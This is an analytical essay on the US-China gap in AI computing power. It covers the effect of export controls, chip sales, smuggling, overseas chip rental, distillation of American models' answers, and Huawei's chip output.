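The comparison between OpenAI and Seed may matter more to the race argument than the averages, because China needs only one developer to reach superintelligence. OpenAI has about five times as much compute as Seed, a much smaller gap than the overall American lead of ten to one. Parrack estimated for Forethought that the leading American laboratory had 3.5 times as much compute as the leading Chinese one. The lag formula would put Seed five months behind OpenAI. It would put DeepSeek, which has a fiftieth of OpenAI's compute, a year behind.

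Zhu Wenjia, who works on the later stages of training ByteDance's models, said at an awards ceremony that the company was still fairly far behind the frontier laboratories. Eastmoney's *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026) reports that Zhu attributed the gap to the leaders' head start, their accumulated research knowledge and engineering experience, and their ample resources. More chips would directly help only with resources, though they would also let ByteDance run the experiments that produce research knowledge.

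### Horinger and Colossus 2

Outsiders can check some of these numbers. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centres from company disclosures and from satellite images of their cooling equipment, which shows roughly how much electricity the chips can use. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

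Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, or about 21,000 B300s, and runs on 170 megawatts. Epoch AI lists a Google site in Nebraska, with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s, as the world's largest in August 2024, so Horinger is a little over two years behind. The record has since doubled every seven months. Epoch expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, an increase of about 75 percent. The record would more than quadruple over the same period if it kept doubling at that rate.

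Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Its best systems also do much less calculation per watt, but that is a smaller problem in China, which has enough power stations to supply a larger site.

A single site is still a poor measure of a country's computing power. By the 7 percent figure, Colossus 2 has around 300,000 B300-equivalents, nearly as many as Pilz and Khan estimate Seed has in total. But Seed's total is about 16 times Horinger's capacity, so its chips must be spread over many sites, some of them abroad. A developer can run experiments and serve customers from scattered sites without much trouble, but a very large training run is harder to spread out because the chips have to keep exchanging data.

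### Whether other estimates agree

Estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese AI computing power range from about five to eleven. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to trace chips and finds that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, also says roughly seven, and Parrack says nine. In 2025 RAND put the ratio at roughly ten, while IFP put it at five for large AI computing systems.

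Epoch AI is the most useful check on IFP because it is a research group, whereas IFP campaigns for the controls. Epoch's lower figure doesn't necessarily contradict Pilz and Khan's. It counts every chip since 2022, including those from the early years when China could buy more freely, so it would understate a gap that has been widening. But smuggled chips are hard to count from customs records. The estimates also aren't fully independent, since IFP took Nvidia's 2024 output from Epoch's data in its earlier calculations.

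The best-known dissenter is Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who said of China's progress in AI computing, "We're very, very close". Huang has an interest in saying so because Nvidia wants to sell in China. Prominent Chinese researchers are more pessimistic. At a conference at Tsinghua University, speakers from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years below 20 percent, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. One of them thought even that might be "highly optimistic".

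Nobody in this dispute has seen a full inventory of Chinese chips. But the estimate of a sevenfold gap would have to be very wrong for China to have as much computing power as America, and sources with quite different interests agree that America is far ahead.

### How much of the gap the controls cause

A gap in compute is evidence of the controls' effect only if China would have bought more chips without them. Limited capital is the obvious alternative explanation. Chan told the House committee that Chinese developers were short of compute because of both the controls and limited capital. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, one and a half times what Alibaba plans to spend over three years. The four big American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, which would give them a large lead even if China could buy any chip it wanted.

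The Chinese government has started to invest more. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes an $8 billion national AI investment fund in 2025, followed in 2026 by a $295 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Even if China spent the whole $295 billion in one year, which is unlikely, it would be less than half of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026. Chinese AI companies also cannot easily pay for more chips out of sales. The six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

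*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. These estimates can be used to roughly separate the effect of the controls from the effect of lower Chinese spending. Together they imply that American companies added 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese companies that year. Without the controls, the same budgets would have bought American companies four times as much.

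This may understate the effect of the controls, because companies spend less when the chips they want aren't for sale. Another estimate starts from China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls began in 2022, which was 26 percent. IFP calculated that if Chinese companies bought that share of Nvidia's planned production in 2026, American companies would get about four times as much new compute as Chinese ones. With a ban and some smuggling, American companies would get nearly twelve times as much.

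Without the controls, the gap would still be about fourfold under both methods. The controls multiply it by 1.6 under one method and by nearly 3 under the other, which the lag formula converts to between one and a half and three and a half months. These figures are rough, and China might not have kept its old share of Nvidia's sales while American spending grew rapidly. Still, money probably accounts for more of the present gap than the controls do.

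The export controls could matter more as Chinese developers' budgets grow, because a ban on buying chips has little effect on a company that can't afford them. A shortage of chips also limits those budgets, because it forces companies to turn away customers whose payments would have bought more. Liang's complaint that DeepSeek was short of chips and not money may be true of the company but not of China as a whole.

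Some supporters of the controls never expected them to create the gap in computing power alone. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes them as half of a strategy, in which the controls restrict China's supply while the United States and its partners build as much compute as they can. Which half produced the gap hardly matters on that view, but it does matter to anyone deciding what to give up for the controls, because most of the American building would presumably continue without them.

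### What selling better chips would have done

In 2025 Nvidia wanted to sell China the B30A, which would have had half of the B300's processing speed and memory bandwidth at about half the price. Halving a chip's performance does little to hold back a buyer who can connect twice as many chips. IFP calculated that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful one made of B300s.

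IFP then worked out how much new compute each country would get in 2026. It assumed that American-designed chips would total 6.89 million B300-equivalents that year, that China would make another 167,000 of its own, and that American buyers would take three-quarters of the American-designed chips that China didn't buy. The result depends on how many of those chips China buys, and on whether factories can make extra chips for Chinese customers or have to divert them from other buyers.

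| Policy in 2026 | American chips that reach China | US advantage if factories make extra | US advantage if output is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | None | 31× | 31× |
| Ban, with smuggling | 4% of all planned output | 11.7× | 11.2× |
| B30A sales, conservative | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0× | 3.3× |
| B30A sales, baseline | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4× | 1.7× |
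| All American chipmakers sell | 45% of all planned output | 1.6× | China leads by 1.1× |

These ratios cover one year's new chips, which would change each country's total only gradually. The 31-fold advantage also depends heavily on assumptions about China's supply. Because China gets only its own chips in that scenario, doubling the assumed Chinese output would halve the ratio. The same change would lower the 4.0 ratio only to about 3.5. Smuggling has a similar effect, since 4 percent of American output is more than everything IFP expected Chinese factories to make.

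The larger sales would also require more money than Chinese companies have been spending. At the reported price of $22,500 a chip, the conservative scenario would cost about $51 billion in one year, roughly what Alibaba planned to invest over three years. At the same price per unit of compute, the scenario in which China pulls ahead would cost about $140 billion, not including buildings, networks or electricity. The Chinese government could find that much, but IFP itself calls the scenario extreme. The conservative scenario is much more plausible, and it would still have cut the US advantage by about two-thirds compared with a ban and some smuggling.

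President Trump refused to allow sales of the B30A. In December 2025, IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* repeated the exercise for Nvidia's previous generation of chips, called Hopper. The best Hopper chip, the H200, was still useful for frontier work, and Hopper chips powered 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters at the time. Matching an American training cluster with H200s would cost about 50 percent more, so IFP assumed that the same Chinese budget would buy 70 percent as much compute in H200s as in B30As. It also assumed up to $15 billion in government subsidies and continued smuggling of better chips.

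With unlimited H200 sales, the United States would add 1.3 to 4.0 times as much new compute as China, depending on Chinese demand. Without exports or smuggling, it would add at least 21 times as much. The B300 can calculate about three times as fast if developers store each number in four bits instead of eight. Hopper and Huawei chips can't do this kind of arithmetic. If American companies used four-bit arithmetic widely, the ratio with unlimited H200 sales would be 2.1 to 6.7, but IFP knew of nobody using it for large training runs at the time.

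The Trump administration approved H200 sales shortly afterwards, but only in limited volumes, and Beijing discouraged its companies from buying foreign chips. The unlimited scenarios therefore describe a policy that neither government adopted. The limit matters because exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which opposes the sales. Three million H200s come to about 800,000 B300-equivalents, more than twice what Seed has now.

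### Whether China could pool its chips

These ratios compare countries or groups of companies, but a single project will train the first superintelligence, if anyone does. American compute belongs to rival companies that won't share it. China's government could force its companies to combine theirs, which might give China the largest single project in the world even with far less compute than the United States.

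The AI Futures Project built this objection into its scenario. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15 percent. Google, the best-supplied American company, had about 15 percent of the world total, though it didn't use all of that for AI, and DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. In the scenario, China starts to pool its chips in 2026 and brings 10 percent of the world total, out of its 15 percent, into one national effort. The leading American company meanwhile grows to between 15 and 20 percent, or 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese effort.

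This only partly answers the objection. A lead of 1.5 to 2 times in compute translates to one or two months under the lag formula, and it depends on the leading American company growing. If that company's share had stayed between 10 and 15 percent, the Chinese project could have caught up.

The newer figures are better for the United States. If China has 10 percent of the world's compute, as Epoch AI's customs data suggest, pooling two-thirds of it would give one project less than 7 percent. OpenAI's 1.8 million B300-equivalents are about 15 percent of the world total, judging by IFP's projections for the end of 2026. OpenAI would then have a little over twice as much compute as the Chinese national project, which is a lead of two or three months under the formula. Pooling would still help China a lot, because without it OpenAI has five times as much compute as Seed.

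China still shows no sign of doing this. American compute seems if anything to be more concentrated, since the top five American developers have ten times as much as the top five Chinese developers, while American companies as a whole have 8.1 times as much as Chinese companies. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance.

Pooling China's computing power in a single project would also be slower and more disruptive than adding up the chips suggests. Chinese companies use a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips in many data centres, and programmers would have to rewrite software to make them work together. The Chinese government could not simply requisition the chips that its companies rent abroad, and the American government could cut off access to them once it noticed. The companies would have to stop serving many of their customers, which would hurt the AI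 Plus initiative. A single project might also choose the wrong approach, whereas rival teams try different ones.

A government that believed superintelligence was close might accept all of that. The United States could respond by pooling its own compute, which would return the ratio between the two projects to roughly eight or eleven. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to agree to work together, or the US government would have to force them to, and by then China might have been running its project for months.

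## American chips and model outputs that still reach Chinese developers

Much of the computing power that Beijing could pool in a national project comes from American chips. Chinese companies buy some of these chips under licence, get others through smugglers, and rent more in data centres outside China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that in 2027 the United States will have about six times as much compute as Chinese companies can use, and that strict enforcement against all three sources would raise this to twelve times. Without such enforcement, the three sources would supply about half of Chinese companies' compute. By the lag formula, losing that half would put Chinese developers about two months further behind.

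Chinese developers also train their models on the answers of American ones, which reduces the number of chips they need in the first place.

### Chips sold under licence

The licensed trade began with the H20, a chip much slower than the H100, which the Trump administration banned and then allowed again in 2025. It then moved on to the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory.

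In January 2026 BIS turned Trump's H200 announcement into a rule, under which it considers each application separately. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) says that exports may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. IFP estimated that this would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s, or roughly 210,000 to 260,000 B300-equivalents. The seller must also certify that American customers won't wait longer for their chips. The government collects its 25 percent by routing the chips through the United States on their way to China and charging a tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

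By January, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, enough to provide about as much compute as one laboratory the size of OpenAI then had. But they also needed their own government's permission to import the chips. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing's approvals and used the factory capacity for its next generation of chips. Later that month, Huang said that the approvals had come and production would restart.

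Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in the quarter ending October 25, as Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the reported price of $27,000 a chip, that would buy about 89,000 H200s, or 23,000 B300-equivalents, which is roughly a tenth of what the volume limit allows. Sales in other quarters would add to this. On November 17, Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia at the time, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

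Beijing's preference for domestic chips may have held down imports of American chips as much as Washington's limits did. Tan (2026) suggests in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that renting chips abroad also made Beijing less eager for the H200. A company that can use Nvidia's newest chips in Malaysia has less need to import the previous generation.

IFP objects that selling H200s to China also leaves fewer chips for Americans. The H200 uses the same memory as Nvidia's newer B200, so making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times the processing power of those H200s. This objection applies to new production. IFP found only weak evidence that American customers wanted the H200s Nvidia already had in stock.

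The American loss has little effect on the race, though. Suppose American developers have ten times as much compute as Chinese ones. A sale that adds 10 percent to the Chinese total would then reduce the American total by 1.7 percent, so most of the change in the ratio comes from China's gain.

### Smuggled chips

Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and since returned, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had never acknowledged smuggling to China before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia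 chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

The seller now agrees that smuggling happens, but estimates of its scale differ enormously. Erich Grunewald, who researches the trade, estimates that smugglers will bring about 20,000 B300-equivalents into China in 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 2,000 to 100,000. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

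The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can power depends on the type of chip. It is reasonable to assume that a B300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and an H100 about 1.4. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would power 750,000 B300s, or over a million H100s with the computing power of only about 280,000 B300s.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presents the public part of SemiAnalysis's evidence, starting with a mismatch in trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships its servers, while China records where its imported servers were made. The value of Taiwanese servers that China reports importing is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports shipping there, so most of these servers must arrive through other countries. That alone proves little, because the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

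Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. The servers that come through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000, more than those going to the United States, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these must contain AI chips. The firm estimates that the trade is worth at least $11 billion in 2026. If a server costs $400,000 and holds eight B300s, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips.

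The table also includes IFP's earlier assumption that smugglers would get 4 percent of American-designed chips into China.

| Source | Original figure | Period | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald | 20,000 B300-equivalents | 2026 | 20,000 (2,000 to 100,000) |
| Nanos and colleagues, trade statistics | $11 billion or more | 2026 | About 220,000, if all are B300 servers |
| IFP's assumption | 4% of planned American output | 2026 | About 280,000 |
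| Nanos and colleagues, total | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Running total | 280,000 to 750,000 |

The estimates differ partly because the 1.5 gigawatts appears to be a running total, while Grunewald's estimate covers one year. But the trade statistics cover that same year and imply eleven times as many chips. For Grunewald's central figure to be right, about nine-tenths of the $11 billion would have to be something other than smuggled AI chips. Some of it probably is, since the average price mixes AI servers with ordinary ones. Licensed H200s also start out in Taiwan, so they may account for some of the mismatch between the two countries' figures. These explanations seem unlikely to cover nine-tenths of the money, so the central estimate looks low. However, the 1.5 gigawatt claim rests largely on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers.

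Smuggling is hard to measure partly because it is small next to the whole industry. IFP projects 6.89 million B300-equivalents of American-designed chips in 2026, and even 220,000 smuggled would be only about 3 percent of that. The same chips matter much more in China, where Grunewald's figure of 20,000 would be over half of what DeepSeek has, and 750,000 would be twice what ByteDance's Seed has.

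Commerce sharply tightened enforcement in November by putting seven Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to receive American technology. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials were investigating over chips it had bought from Nvidia. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Rhodium Group recounts press reports that Commerce had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and had delayed the blacklisting for months.

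Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have paused loans for related data centres. Chips were already scarce. In early November the black-market price of a rack of B300s reached $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

### Computing rented abroad

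Rental is probably the largest of these channels. By one estimate, Chinese companies can use about 670,000 B300-equivalents in data centres abroad, a third of all the compute available to them, though Pilz and Khan's ratios imply about a quarter. King (2026) argued in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of America's cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 percent to China's compute.

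The known deals vary widely in size. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 9,000 B300s. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train financial and scientific models. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia. Tan notes that INF Tech had enough chips to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one, so the concern is about the largest customers and the total across all customers.

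All of this was legal, because export controls applied to the chips themselves, which never entered China. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the controls did not cover providing computing power over a network, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

Under a rule that BIS filed on November 16, 2026 and put into force three days later, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and it also covers later transfers and changes in how a data centre uses the chips.

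Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. About 200 B300s reach the threshold, and linked data centres count as one. INF Tech's cluster had about seven times the threshold amount, and Tencent's deal covered about 45 times that amount.

The main dates are:

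- December 19, 2026: the end of a 30-day grace period for some shipments that were already on their way.
- January 19, 2027: the deadline for public comments on the rule.
- February 17, 2027: the end of the 90 days in which data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold must get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because Lutnick considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Only buyers with American headquarters are exempt, and only if the supplier reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one, though it still needs a licence to use new chips there to serve large Chinese customers.

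The biggest gap in the controls is inside the United States. A sale between companies within the country is not an export, so BIS has little power over who rents the chips afterwards. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in America and use it from abroad. Tan thinks Chinese companies are probably renting chips in America, but that they prefer other countries because the US government can monitor American data centres more easily. The Remote Access Security Act would cover rentals in America and abroad.

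Chips already installed in data centres abroad are another difficulty. The threat of losing access to future chips matters less to existing operators that don't plan to expand. Many Chinese customers have contracts for five to seven years. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "contestable".

Enforcing the rule will be a lot of work for BIS. Tan cites government audits that found the agency stretched by controlling physical chips alone. BIS may also be reluctant to enforce the rule. It announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to publish it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

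Shortly before the rule came out, Nvidia told its cloud partners to get at least 51 percent of their revenue from customers outside China, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. The rule's threshold is far stricter for any large operator. Within ten days of the announcement, B300 rental prices were falling and Asian data centres were looking for American customers, according to Stan (2026) in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*. This suggests that Chinese companies had made up much of the demand.

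Tan's article came out in May, before the rule, but it contains the best arguments against cutting off rental:

- Washington can watch what Chinese customers do on rented chips, because American surveillance law lets it collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad.
- A threat to cut off rental is useful in negotiations, and the government can carry it out only once.
- Data centres in third countries may turn to Chinese chips if American ones come with too many conditions.
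- China may retaliate. After an earlier expansion of American controls in 2025, and new tariffs, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, and it controls 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing.

China may retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS filed the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

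Timing complicates the case for cutting off rented chips now, especially for people who believe in a race to superintelligence. A Chinese company that owns chips can keep using them whatever Washington decides, but one that rents them can lose access within days. If the decisive year is 2029, it might be better to let Chinese companies depend on rented chips until then. By the formula, suddenly losing a third of their compute would set them back only a little over a month, but the disruption could delay them longer. Before the cutoff, though, they would use the chips to train models and improve their methods. Washington would also have to recognise the decisive year when it came, and act despite the customers and governments that had come to profit from the trade.

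Rhodium Group examined a version of this policy, in which Trump lets Chinese companies keep renting but only from large American cloud companies. It estimates that the American lead in compute would shrink from seven times in 2027 to between three and five times by 2030, depending on how many chips China makes for itself.

### Training on American models' answers

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. People call the stronger model the teacher and the other the student.

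Distillation saves compute because finding a good answer usually takes far more calculation than learning from one. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a hard problem hundreds of times before it succeeds often enough to learn much. A student model trained on the teacher model's worked solution can skip most of those attempts, because the American company has already done the search on its own chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to keep a useful answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

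Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters.

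A rough calculation shows how little compute that takes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). If each example was 2,000 tokens long, one pass through all of them would have taken about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Alibaba originally trained the model on about 18 trillion tokens, which would have taken roughly 800,000 times as much compute.

Later projects were more systematic. Alibaba's researchers used two OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. Researchers at the food-delivery company Meituan and the same Shanghai university had GPT-4o plan how a group of AI agents should divide a programming problem, and trained a smaller model to do the planning.

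Beijing encourages distillation in general, as a way to get cheap AI into factories, but Reuters found no government document with instructions for companies to distil American models. Published papers also contain little about how the leading Chinese developers trained their best models, since a company that broke OpenAI's terms to train a model would be unlikely to disclose it in a paper.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is over 3,000 times as many answers as the Shanghai team used. Outsiders can't check the figures, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it argues that America's main task is to stop making it easier for China to catch up. Even at 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, a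 small fraction of a frontier model's training data. But they would be chosen to teach the skills that are hardest to learn from ordinary text.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without answers from American models, and no Chinese company has published such a comparison for a frontier model. Distillation doesn't explain at least one advance, the efficient design of DeepSeek-V3.

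OpenAI and Anthropic both place restrictions on training competing models with their models' outputs. Since releasing o1 in 2024, OpenAI has also shown users only a summary of its reasoning models' working, and it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A model trained on the full working can learn much more than one trained only on final answers. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026) describes in *AI* how American AI companies and the US government moved against chip smuggling, chip rental and distillation at the same time in November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, counts this crackdown among the main pressures on Chinese developers.

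No countermeasure can fully prevent distillation, because an answer that is useful to a customer is also useful for training. Distillation is also legal, and developers everywhere use it. When Commerce officials raised the subject at a meeting in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

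A developer that relies on distillation alone can't overtake the leader, because it has to wait for the leader to release a model before it can collect any answers. It then has to train its own model, which might take three months, while the leader works on the next one. The student model can still beat its teacher at some things. If the teacher solves a kind of mathematics problem half the time, the developer can use a computer to check the solutions and keep only the correct ones, so the student learns from more accurate answers than the teacher usually gives. The student can also learn from several teachers and then continue with reinforcement learning. But the leader can do all of this too, sooner and with far more chips, and it can use models that it hasn't released.

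Distillation can shorten the lag. If it made a tenfold shortage of compute no worse than a threefold one, the formula would give a lag of a little over three months instead of seven. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on distillation too heavily will stay dependent on other people's breakthroughs. That dependence would prevent a country from winning a race to build superintelligence, but a country that mainly wants good, cheap models for its factories could accept it.

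## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

Beijing is less willing to depend on foreign chips than on the answers of foreign AI models. It began its biggest push for a domestic chip industry in 2014, but Chinese companies kept buying better chips from abroad for years. Critics of the export controls say that Washington then helped Beijing by making foreign chips hard to get, which pushed these companies toward domestic ones.

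### The backfire argument

While Nvidia's best chips are on sale in China, a Chinese AI company has little reason to buy Huawei's Ascend chips, which are slower and harder to program. If Washington bans Nvidia's chips, the company has to buy from Huawei or a smaller Chinese maker such as Cambricon. Huawei spends the revenue on designing better chips. Its new customers find faults in its software and help fix them, which makes the chips easier for the next customer to use. After a few years, perhaps none of them will want to go back to Nvidia, and Huawei can compete with Nvidia in other countries. By then the United States has lost a large market and the research its companies would have paid for with the revenue, and it can no longer cut off China's supply of AI chips.

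Nvidia has the most obvious interest in this argument. When Huang lobbied Trump over the H20 in 2025, he warned that the company stood to lose $5.5 billion, according to Blablová and Rahman. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, also argues that the controls have helped Huawei. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reaches a similar conclusion from the history of Chinese industrial policy. One of its three authors is a trade lawyer who specialises in semiconductors.

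Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware). CSIS counts at least nine Chinese companies that have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips, and Alibaba has reportedly delivered over 100,000 of its own.

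Nvidia has lost less than the argument implies, at least during the AI boom. Chris McGuire, writing for CFR in December 2025, pointed out that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand, so it could usually sell the chips it couldn't sell in China to someone else. The argument's weakest step for now is the claim that more revenue would help Huawei make better chips, because Huawei can't buy what it needs most.

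### What limits Huawei's output

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's newer chips, has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print fine circuits with an older kind of lithography, exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted patterns. This takes longer, costs more and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense until 2030.

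A single defect can ruin a die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies (the yield) shrinks exponentially with their size:

*Y* = *e*^(−*DA*)

*D* is the number of defects per unit of area, and *A* is the die's area. Suppose 70 percent of the dies work when SMIC makes a 137-square-millimetre phone chip for Huawei. Epoch AI calculates that, at the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

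The formula may explain why Huawei followed the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, with a slower chip, the Ascend 950. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in the example, the yield would be 18 percent for the larger die and 35 percent for the smaller one, and more of the smaller dies fit on each wafer. By Epoch AI's measure, a 910C is equivalent to about three-quarters of an Nvidia H100, and a 950 to only half.

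SMIC probably has enough capacity, though. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of them.

The tightest limit on China's AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it from abroad before the American ban of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Epoch AI therefore estimates Huawei's 2026 output by working out where the memory for each chip could come from.

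| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably made by CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung memory stockpiled in 2024, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The smuggling figures are speculative because they come from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory. The total of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. Those chips would have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, or roughly 230,000 B300s. That is more than the 167,000 that IFP had assumed for all of China's chipmakers, but less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce.

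McGuire's forecast was close to this. Under his aggressive assumptions, Huawei's computing output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. His middle case was under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. The aggressive case assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many, which would still leave it far behind Nvidia.

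Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. This seems a little low, because half of Huawei's chips in 2026 use a slower memory that the estimate leaves out. Chinese memory production is also growing fast. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's output of wafers for high-bandwidth memory to grow from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. On optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI thinks Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, compared with 23 million for Nvidia in 2026.

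### A bigger share of a smaller supply

TrendForce, a market research firm, projected that Chinese makers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS. Nvidia had about 90 percent of it before the controls. People who think the controls have backfired cite these market shares, while people who think they are working cite Huawei's output, which is only a few percent of Nvidia's. Both views can be right, because Chinese makers can gain share in their home market while still producing far less than Nvidia.

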